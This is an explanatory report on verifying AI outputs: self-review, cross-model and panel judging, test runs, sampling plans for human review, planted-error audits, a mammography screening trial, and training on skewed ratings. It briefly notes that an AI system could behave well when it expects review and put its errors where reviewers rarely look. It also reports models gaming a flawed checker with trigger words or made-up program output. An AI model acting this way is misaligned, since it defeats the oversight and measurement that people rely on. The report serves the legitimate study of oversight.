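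A model can review its own work in a fresh session, without the original conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) argued that this should help because the model then reads its work as outside text. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), tested the idea more carefully on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A review in the original session found 28% of the errors on average, and a fresh review found 27%. The fresh reviews contained fewer other complaints, but the overall difference was not significant. A second review in the original session found only 23%.

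Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't solve the problem either. Jin and colleagues didn't tell their six small models who wrote each answer, yet a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

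These false acceptances persisted when the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers. After five rounds, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still accepted by the model. The models had corrected only 1.5–5.9%.

Stronger models vary in how well they check themselves. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had mathematical experts grade 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad problems. Gemini caught a smaller share of the faulty steps in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's faulty steps, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. Jin and colleagues adjusted for this possibility, so their evidence that models favor their own errors is stronger, but it covers only small models.

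A fresh review by the same model can still repair errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems, then review each program without running it or remembering how it had written it. The share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. The study didn't compare a review with a second attempt from scratch, so some of this gain may come from the extra time spent on each problem.

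### Asking a different model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. They measured a checker's gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers it checked. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points.

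For the recent reasoning models in the study, checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked other models in its family, and most when it checked models from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers were more like their own. Models that were better at solving the problems also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family.

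The gain from self-checking was small, possibly because these models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Differences in model strength partly confound the comparison between families. When a strong model checks answers from other families, many of those answers come from weaker models and leave more room for improvement. Gorbett and colleagues compared false agreement directly and found only a small benefit from mixing families.

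Song's study of paired reviews couldn't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more able one. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer, finding about 40% of the errors per review. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, and the mixed pair led that pair by only 4.1 points (interval −2.1 to 10.3).

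The measurement may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program matched complaints to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions. Because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, the program may have failed to credit some of Claude's findings. These reviews were also among the better ones, and the share of planted errors found by a mixed pair ranged from 45% to 57% across runs.

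Using a different model as a checker helps little if that model is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found only 20–24% of the planted errors, fewer than Claude found in its own work. Pandit and colleagues saw the same problem in mathematics, where the weakest checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

Xiang and colleagues also swapped the roles of author and reviewer. The reviewer could return the program unchanged or rewrite it, so a review could make the program worse as well as better.

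| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke thirteen, so it made Claude's work worse despite being a different model. A good author leaves few errors to repair and many correct programs to break, so its reviewer needs a very low rate of false alarms. Claude was a useful reviewer of GPT-5.5's programs, but Claude working alone got 106 programs right at about half the cost of having GPT-5.5 write and Claude review. Anyone with access to a stronger model should consider using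 it as the author before using it as the checker.

### Running tests

Some work can be checked without a second opinion. A program can check a finished Sudoku against the rules much faster than anyone can solve the puzzle. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on logical and mathematical tasks and less on questions of fact, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the author.

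For software, the equivalent is to run the code. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models write programs for 463 problems and seven other models judge the 3,241 programs without running them. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests. Shu compared the judges with a check that ran only the first fifth of those tests.

| Checker | Accuracy | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
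|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the seven judges | 82.4% | about 58% | about 12% |
| Best single judge | 87.2% | about 44% | about 2% |
| First fifth of the tests | 87.6% | about 37% | none |

The last two columns, calculated from the accuracies and error rates in Shu's paper, show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Since 80.4% of the programs were correct, a checker that accepted everything would have been 80.4% accurate. The most accurate checker in the table rejected the fewest faulty programs, and the least accurate rejected the most. A company that is more concerned about missing faults than wasting time on false alarms could reasonably prefer the panel, although nearly half of the programs it rejected were correct.

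The tests were part of the set that defined a correct program, so they could never reject a correct one. In practice, a test can be wrong or cover too little. Ron and colleagues' missile-interceptor programs had all passed 200 tests, and many still contained the same geometric mistake. If the program's author also writes the tests, a misreading of the specification can end up in both. Tests are a more independent check when they come from someone else or from recorded examples of what the program should do.

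The tests took about 49 milliseconds per program, compared with 5.7 seconds for one judge's verdict, so there was no need to limit their use.

### Asking a person

People have experience that a model's training data doesn't fully cover, and they can phone a customer or examine a patient. A model's errors also tend to overlap less with people's errors than with another model's, as Shi and colleagues found in tests on AI safety questions.

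A human reviewer's competence matters as much as a model reviewer's. A person is most useful as a checker when the case is within their expertise and they record their own judgment before seeing the model's.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Instead of choosing one checker, a developer can ask several models and take a majority vote. The effective number of votes describes how much their correlated errors reduce the value of such a panel. Suppose each of *k* judges gets a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct verdict, and these records all have the same variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the records has a variance of σ²/*k*. If every pair has an error correlation of φ, the variance is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. A panel of *n* independent judges would have the same variance if

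*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

When the correlations differ between pairs, φ is their average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

| Judges | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
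| 21 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Upper limit (1/φ) | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

Three judges with a correlation of 0.1 score higher on this measure than 21 judges with a correlation of 0.391. Once a panel has about five judges, finding less correlated judges helps much more than adding similar ones.

Kohli's judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was a useful sign that an answer was right. But all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 items, which independent judges of this accuracy would almost never do. On another 22 items all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement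 was at least visible.

The panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. On three other tests, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7%, 91.2% to 88.7% and 95.5% to 92.7%. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable labels. On every test, these methods recovered at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. However, a developer needs cases with known answers to find the best judge, and the best judge was not the same on every test.

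Human annotators looked more independent than the models, with ten human labels worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Part of this difference comes from the method. Without records of individual annotators, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 given to each item. Labels drawn this way are correlated only through the difficulty of the item, so any habits that particular annotators share across items disappear. The reference answer was also the annotators' own majority view. For both reasons, the true gap between people and models may be smaller.

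Much larger panels of models did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three language tasks and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The models did somewhat better at reproducing how people's opinions divide, for example 60% for one label and 40% for another. For that, they were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels.

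Other studies also found little benefit from combining judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was 89.61% accurate, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Debates between judges were never more accurate than the strongest participant. Rao and Callison-Burch found no set of ratings on which a jury was reliably better than the best judge.

### When a panel beats its best member

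Even independent judges can make a panel worse if they are much weaker than its best member. Suppose a judge who is right 90% of the time gets two independent colleagues who are each right 70% of the time. The majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so the strong judge would do better alone. With colleagues who are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. In general, if the best judge's accuracy is *p* and both colleagues' accuracy is *q*, the vote helps only if

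(*q* / (1 − *q*))² > *p* / (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.9, the colleagues must be right more than 75% of the time. If their errors are positively correlated with the best judge's, the colleagues usually have to be even more accurate.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) describe a panel that did beat all its members. Seven models, each with three different prompts, checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The majority vote of these 21 judges was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Yet the panel was worth only about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's, so a developer can't tell from the effective number of votes whether a panel will beat its best member. The typical judge in this panel was 88% accurate, fairly close to the best, which may partly explain why voting helped.

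The reference answers favoured the panel, though. Each description came with a label from the system that generated it, and the researchers accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 88.9% of the products, so the panel was marked correct on all of them and any single judge who disagreed was marked wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 errors, from which the researchers estimate that about 2% of all the final labels are wrong. The best judge would have had to be right on roughly three-quarters of the mislabelled products to match the panel's true accuracy. The panel's lead is probably real, but it may be smaller than three points.

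Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between models. A developer who can collect only a few verdicts should get them from different models.

The most accurate models don't always make the best panel either. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Panel accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the removed judges had largely duplicated the others' mistakes. Li and colleagues chose the panels by their scores, so gains this small need to be confirmed on new cases.

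### Giving the tests a vote

Shu tried to improve a panel by replacing the vote of one randomly chosen judge with a different kind of evidence, the result of the light test run. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, although the effective number of votes hardly changed (2.61 before and 2.57 after).

The whole gain came from four-to-three votes, because replacing one of seven votes with the test result can't overturn a majority of five or more. On the 16.2% of programs with a four-to-three split, the replacement raised accuracy by 11.2 points. In two other comparisons, the gain on decisions made by one vote was 10.4 points with nine judges and 23.3 points with harder problems.

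This is a good reason to run an expensive check only on close votes, if the rules require a panel and give the check a single vote. Letting the test result decide all four-to-three votes raised the panel's accuracy further, to 85.6%. But the panel made 370 of its 569 errors on votes that were not close, where one more vote could not change the result. The tests alone and the best judge alone were each more accurate than any version of the panel.

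It also makes little sense to count a test result as just one vote. A program that crashes on an input it should handle is faulty, even if seven other opinions are favourable. In Shu's data, every program that failed a test was faulty, so letting any failure overrule the panel could only have improved the panel's accuracy. A passed test is much weaker evidence, because about 63% of the faulty programs passed the light test run. It would make sense to reject programs that fail and send the rest to a judge.

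### Weighing accuracy and independence

These results favour choosing an additional checker by how many errors it would catch that the current checks miss, which depends on both its accuracy and its independence from those checks. Suppose an author makes 100 errors and the present checker, a language model, misses 30 of them. A second language model misses only 25 alone, but 24 of those are among the 30 that the first missed, so it would catch six more. A set of tests misses 50 alone but only 12 of the 30, so it would catch 18 more, which makes it the better addition despite its lower accuracy.

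This comparison needs only one batch of cases with known answers, as long as the batch contains enough of the author's errors. The same batch also shows how many correct outputs each candidate checker would reject.

When several possible checkers look similar, one that uses a different source of evidence is usually better than another opinion of the same kind. For example, a checker could compare an invoice with the bank record, or a quotation with the original document. A language model can do this if it opens the document and compares the wording. If it only reads the answer and judges whether it seems right, it relies on much the same knowledge as the author.

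However, using different evidence doesn't guarantee that checkers make independent errors. In Shu's main experiment, the light test run's errors correlated with the judges' errors at 0.31, slightly more than the judges' errors correlated with each other (0.28). On the harder problems, these correlations were −0.04 and 0.26. The tests were useful in both cases, but only the results on the harder problems fit the idea that tests and judges make errors on different programs.

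Sometimes no such evidence exists, as with a research proposal or an unfinished argument. The most accurate judge available, given time to reason, is then a better starting point than a large panel. Pandit and colleagues found that letting the small model gpt-oss-20B reason longer raised its proof-checking score from 60 to 71 out of 100, while taking a majority vote of up to 16 of its quick verdicts brought no meaningful improvement.

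## Deciding which outputs to review and how many

People can usually read only a small part of what an AI system produces. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Which outputs people need to read, and how many, depends on the structure of the errors.

### What a spot check can show

Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are wrong and the errors fall at random. If a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen outputs, the chance of seeing at least one error is

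1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of outputs contain an error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Rarer errors need proportionally larger samples, so an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs for the same 95% chance. The total number of outputs hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

A random sample with no errors only sets an upper limit on the true error rate. With 95% confidence, that limit is about 3/*n* for a sample of *n* outputs, which is 3% for 100 outputs and 1% for 300. The team should also fix the sample size in advance. If the error rate is 1%, a team that keeps drawing new samples of 100 until one has no errors has about a 90% chance of getting one within five tries.

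A spot check is even less likely to find an error when errors come in clusters. Suppose a system reads invoices in batches of ten, one batch per supplier. It gets every invoice wrong in 1% of the batches and none wrong in the others, so the overall error rate is still 1%. If a reviewer reads ten whole batches, or 100 outputs, the chance of seeing an error is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, because the first invoice in each batch already shows whether the other nine are wrong. Reading one invoice from each of 100 batches brings the chance back to 63%. If an invoice is wrong, the reviewer should read the rest of its batch, which here contains nine more errors.

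### Three plans for the same budget

A random sample measures the error rate but catches few errors, since most of the outputs in it are correct. Reviewers who want to catch errors will choose outputs with warning signs. Suppose an AI model at a company produces 10,000 outputs a week, of which 400 are wrong, and the company's reviewers have time to read 1,000. The model marks its confidence in each output as high or low, and a second model checks every output. For simplicity, the reviewers recognise every error they read.

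Reviewers could read the 1,000 outputs on which the checker disagrees, or the 1,000 with low confidence. Under a mixed plan, they would read all 400 outputs with both disagreement and low confidence, and take random samples from the rest: 300 confident outputs on which the checker disagrees, 100 low-confidence outputs on which it agrees, and 200 confident outputs on which it agrees.

| Group | Outputs | Errors | Errors left: disagreements only | Errors left: low confidence only | Errors left: mixed plan |
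|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, checker disagrees | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High confidence, checker disagrees | 600 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Low confidence, checker agrees | 600 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 35 |
| High confidence, checker agrees | 8,400 | 168 | 168 | 168 | 164 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 210 | 258 | 244 |

Reading only the disagreements catches the most errors here, 190 compared with 156 under the mixed plan, because 200 reviews of disagreements would find 38 errors on average, while 200 reviews of confident, agreed outputs find only about four. But if reviewers never read a confident, agreed output, their records will look the same whether that group contains 20 errors or 1,000.

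With a random sample from every group, the company can estimate the total by multiplying each group's size by the error rate in its sample:

400 × 25% + 600 × 15% + 600 × 7% + 8,400 × 2% = 400

Dividing the 156 errors by the 1,000 reviews would give an error rate of 15.6%, nearly four times the true rate. Statisticians call this verification bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that the weighted estimate works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because the estimate uses confidence only to sort the outputs into groups.

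The best way to divide the reviews depends on whether the purpose is to estimate the error rate or to catch errors, and the mixed plan is a compromise between the two. The same paper simulated audits that each reviewed 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when every confidence level got the same number of reviews, and by 2.5 when each level's reviews were in proportion to its size. So a company that only wants to know its error rate should mostly review the large group of confident outputs, while one that wants to catch errors should focus on the riskiest groups.

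Its random share is also rather small. Four errors in 200 reviews are compatible with a true error rate of 0.5% to 5%, or about 45 to 425 errors among the 8,400 outputs. After five similar weeks, the company would have found about 20 errors in 1,000 reviews, which would narrow the range to 1.2–3.1% if the system and its work hadn't changed.

### What the two kinds of warning sign miss in practice

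*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how many errors reviewers would miss if they checked only low-confidence answers. Three small open models answered about 6,100 questions on company accounts, and an answer counted as confident if eight further attempts all matched it. Reviewers who read the 20% of answers with the weakest confidence signals would catch 32–38% of all errors but only 7–25% of confident errors. Reading a random 20% would catch 20% of both, so for one of the models, review by confidence was clearly worse than random review at finding confident errors.

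The benefit for the unread answers was modest too. If a share *e* of answers is wrong, and reviewers read a share *b* and catch a share *c* of the errors, the error rate among the unread answers is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *b*)

The Qwen3 model in the study got 30% of its answers wrong. Reviewing the 20% of answers in which it was least confident would catch 38% of these errors and leave 23% of the unreviewed answers wrong. Wang got better results with a classifier that used the models' internal activity. It caught 26–40% of the confident errors for the same amount of review, but it requires access to the model's weights and had to be retrained for each task.

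Reviewing only the outputs on which models disagree can leave most of the work unread. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four open models search 15,600 annual reports for numerical limits that lenders impose on a company, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four gave the same answer for about 89% of the reports, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have skipped those.

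Two stronger models then read a random sample of the reports in full. About 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no limit did contain one (95% interval 2.5–9.2%), or about 1% under a narrower definition. All four models missed roughly one in eight of the reports that contained a limit. The 16 misses in the sample all came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages the software selected for them to read, and none came from a model overlooking a clause it had been asked to record. Adding a fifth model under the same rules would therefore hardly have helped. The two readers were also models and may share some errors of their own, but without the random sample there would have been no estimate of what the four models missed. Gun recommends that anyone who relies on agreement between models read such a sample.

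Amoei and colleagues seem to advise the opposite, since they want hospital reviewers to read cases with particular triggers, such as an unsupported citation or a rare disease, instead of a fixed share of all cases. But they also want hospitals to keep counting errors on samples from everyday practice, and those samples can serve as the random share if the hospital draws them at random.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

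Reviewers overlook some errors, and planting errors to see how many they catch is one way to estimate how many real ones they miss. If they caught 45 of 50 planted errors (90%) and also found 180 real ones, there were probably about 200 real errors, of which they missed 20. This works only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the reviewers caught just 70% of the real errors, those 180 were out of about 257, and they missed 77.

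Planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review circuit designs written as code. On the same 42 designs, the models missed real bugs, all made by AI code writers, in 28 of 504 reviews and planted bugs in 9 of 504. A planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one is in AI-written code that looks right.

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a score that decides whether users see an AI system's answers about a database. Checks by an AI judge withheld 70–90% of planted errors, but the complete score withheld only 43.7% of the system's actual wrong answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because each check was tested on the kind of error its designers anticipated. But planted errors are usually ones that somebody anticipated,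 which is a good reason to distrust high catch rates on them.

It is better to plant the system's own past mistakes in new material. When there are too few of those, people have to invent subtle errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a first set of errors in scientific papers so basic that models found practically all of them. Harder ones came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure. Spreading the errors over many documents also helps, since *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports an apparent gain in finding planted defects that depended on a single case.

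A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted error. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A reviewer could flag every faulty output by flagging everything, so the test also needs correct outputs. The twelve models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs only 59 times.

Two checkers who work separately offer another estimate. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces it to the mathematician George Pólya, who suggested in 1975 that if two proofreaders find *a* and *b* errors, and *c* of these are the same, then

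total errors ≈ *ab* / *c*

If two proofreaders each find 60 errors and 36 of these are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. The second proofreader found 36 of the first one's 60 errors, or 60%, and so presumably found 60% of all errors. Together they found 84, which leaves an estimated 16 that neither found.

The method assumes that the two proofreaders miss errors independently. Suppose there are again 100 errors and each proofreader finds 60, but they share blind spots, so 50 of the errors they find are the same. The estimate is 60 × 60 / 50 = 72. Together they have found 70, so they will believe two errors remain when there are 30. The more their blind spots overlap, the more thorough their work appears. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French studies that applied the method to disease registers,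 gives the same warning and recommends at least three sources, which make it possible to test for dependence. But a third model with the same misconception would not reveal the dependence.

AI checkers can miss many of the same errors. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), the best AI reviewers each found about three-quarters of the known security flaws. If their misses were independent, three such reviewers would together find about 98%, but the top three found about 90%, and 23 flaws were missed by all eight reviewers in the study.

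False alarms push the estimate up instead. If each proofreader in the independent example also reports 20 mistakes that aren't mistakes, and these don't match, the formula gives 80 × 80 / 36, or about 178. Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals by their DNA. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody finds again. Somebody should therefore confirm each reported error before it enters the formula.

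Reviewing a random sample of the outputs both checkers accepted gives an estimate of the remaining errors that doesn't assume the checkers are independent. Suppose the 100 errors were in 1,000 outputs, and the two checkers with shared blind spots accepted 930, including the 30 errors they both missed. A careful reviewer who reads a random 200 of these will find about six errors. If only two errors remained, as the formula suggested, the reviewer would most likely find none. But a system that chose its errors deliberately would make all these estimates unreliable. It could behave well when it expected a review, and it could concentrate its errors where reviewers seldom look, as *Queue & AI* (2026) warns that human adversaries might.

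### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening offers the best evidence on letting an AI system decide how much human attention each case gets. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to screening with AI. The AI rated the risk of cancer in each scan. One radiologist read the scans rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

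| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, summarises that analysis and also reports a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The rule alone would produce about the same saving. If one scan in ten gets two readings and the rest get one, radiologists make 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

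The trial measured what the readers missed by counting cancers diagnosed between screenings, although some of these may have been invisible at the time of the scan. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that the AI-supported method was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

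The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Even if the AI group had had as many cancers between screenings as the other group (1.76 per 1,000 women), its sensitivity would have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for years. According to the position paper, finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

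Two features of the trial limit what other users of AI can take from it. The women in the AI group got both the new reading rule and the software's help with detection, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A radiologist also read every scan. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the trial's version of the software gave its highest score to 642 of 737 cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening. The other 95, or 13%, would have gone to a single radiologist under the Swedish rule. The software had rated 32 of these 95 as low risk, so without any reading of low-risk scans, screening would probably have missed those 32. The trial therefore supports reviewing the AI's confident cases less, but not skipping them.

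### Actions that nobody can undo

Reviewing a sample of finished work is enough only if people can still repair the mistakes. A shop can pay a refund that its assistant wrongly refused, but it may not be able to recover a customer's deleted files. If one of 1,000 planned deletions is wrong, a random review of 300 will miss it 70% of the time. An agent should therefore get approval from a person or a reliable test before each action that can't be undone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the first warning, then to the review and the repair, but even a short delay is too long if the agent deletes files that have no backup.

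*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on the chance of an error, the harm it would cause, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer can still do anything about the error. For example, if a deletion has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and a wrong deletion costs €10,000, the expected loss is €10. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong deletions saves €8 on average, so a €5 review is worthwhile. The same review of a €20 refund with a 10% chance of being wrong saves at most €2 on average, which is less than the review costs, even though the error is a hundred times as likely.

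A company also needs a rule for stopping the whole system. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to name people who can pause a tool. For irreversible actions, pausing after the first confirmed error makes sense because the error may be systematic. Rerunning the case, perhaps twenty times, in a safe copy of the system will usually show whether it is.

### Measuring again after an update

An update can change which cases a system gets wrong while its error rate stays the same, so comparing error rates alone can miss the change. Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of the mammography software on 117,709 Norwegian scans. Of 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, the old version gave its highest score to 90 and the new version to 89, but 23 cancers had gained the highest score and 24 had lost it. The new version did clearly better on cancers that radiologists had found at screening, giving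 the highest score to 689 of 737 instead of 642, yet 11 of these cancers also lost that score.

After an update, the first step is to run the new version on stored cases with known answers and compare it with the old version case by case. The company also has to re-estimate the catch rate, the overlap between checkers and the error rate in each group, because the earlier estimates describe the old version.

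Stored cases can't show whether the incoming work has changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography software on current patients in British clinics. It found that the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold for suspicion needed resetting. Reviewing a random sample of new outputs can reveal such changes, and the sample should be larger for a while after an update. Suppose the error rate used to be 1%, and the company investigates if it finds seven or more errors in 300 random outputs. It will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time, and it will notice a rise to 3% about 80% of the time. It would usually miss a rise to 2%, so a company that needs to detect a change that small needs a larger sample.

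## Training AI on judgments that are themselves skewed

When reviewers only check finished work, each mistake lets one bad output through. If a developer also trains the model on their judgments, the same mistake can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Random mistakes largely average out over many examples, but the model can learn a consistent one.

### A worked example

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to a question and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

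Suppose two teams each rate 10,000 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. The first team errs at random on 20% of them, making 2,000 mistakes. The second team always prefers the longer answer on technical questions, which make up 20% of the comparisons, and makes no mistakes on the rest. If the longer answer is right on half of the technical questions, the second team makes 1,000 mistakes.

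| Comparison | First team prefers the right answer | Second team prefers the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 80% | 100% |
| Technical question, right answer longer | 80% | 100% |
| Technical question, right answer shorter | 80% | 0% |

In the standard theory of RLHF, training changes the odds that the model gives one answer rather than another:

odds after training = odds before training × (odds that raters prefer the answer)^(1/β)

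The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The first team prefers right answers by 4 to 1, so with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4¹⁰, or about a million. A model that gave the right answer half the time before training will give it almost always afterwards, despite the team's 2,000 mistakes. The second team made half as many mistakes, but training on its ratings makes the model answer technical questions at length, whether or not the answer is right, and more ratings from the same team won't fix this.

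Even a slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose the second team instead goes by length on a random fifth of all comparisons. When two answers are equally good, it will choose the longer one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Since 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, a model that wrote the longer version half the time before training will write it 98% of the time afterwards. Real training usually stops before this theoretical end point, and real reward models can't always distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

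In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the same process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than answers that don't. They derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible.

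Real rating errors are unlikely to be purely random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, are unreliable, and argues that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction. If so, comparing their ratings with each other wouldn't reveal the error.

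### Which errors training tolerates

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of different errors by building them into an otherwise perfect checker. It uses the checker's verdicts to train two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers.

| Error built into the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
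| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, because the model first has to learn to avoid the format |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The last two checkers had the same kind of flaw, but the models responded to them differently. With "Certainly", the model began its answer with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a computer program and made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with a perfect checker. Accuracy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong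 answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to how far accuracy will fall.

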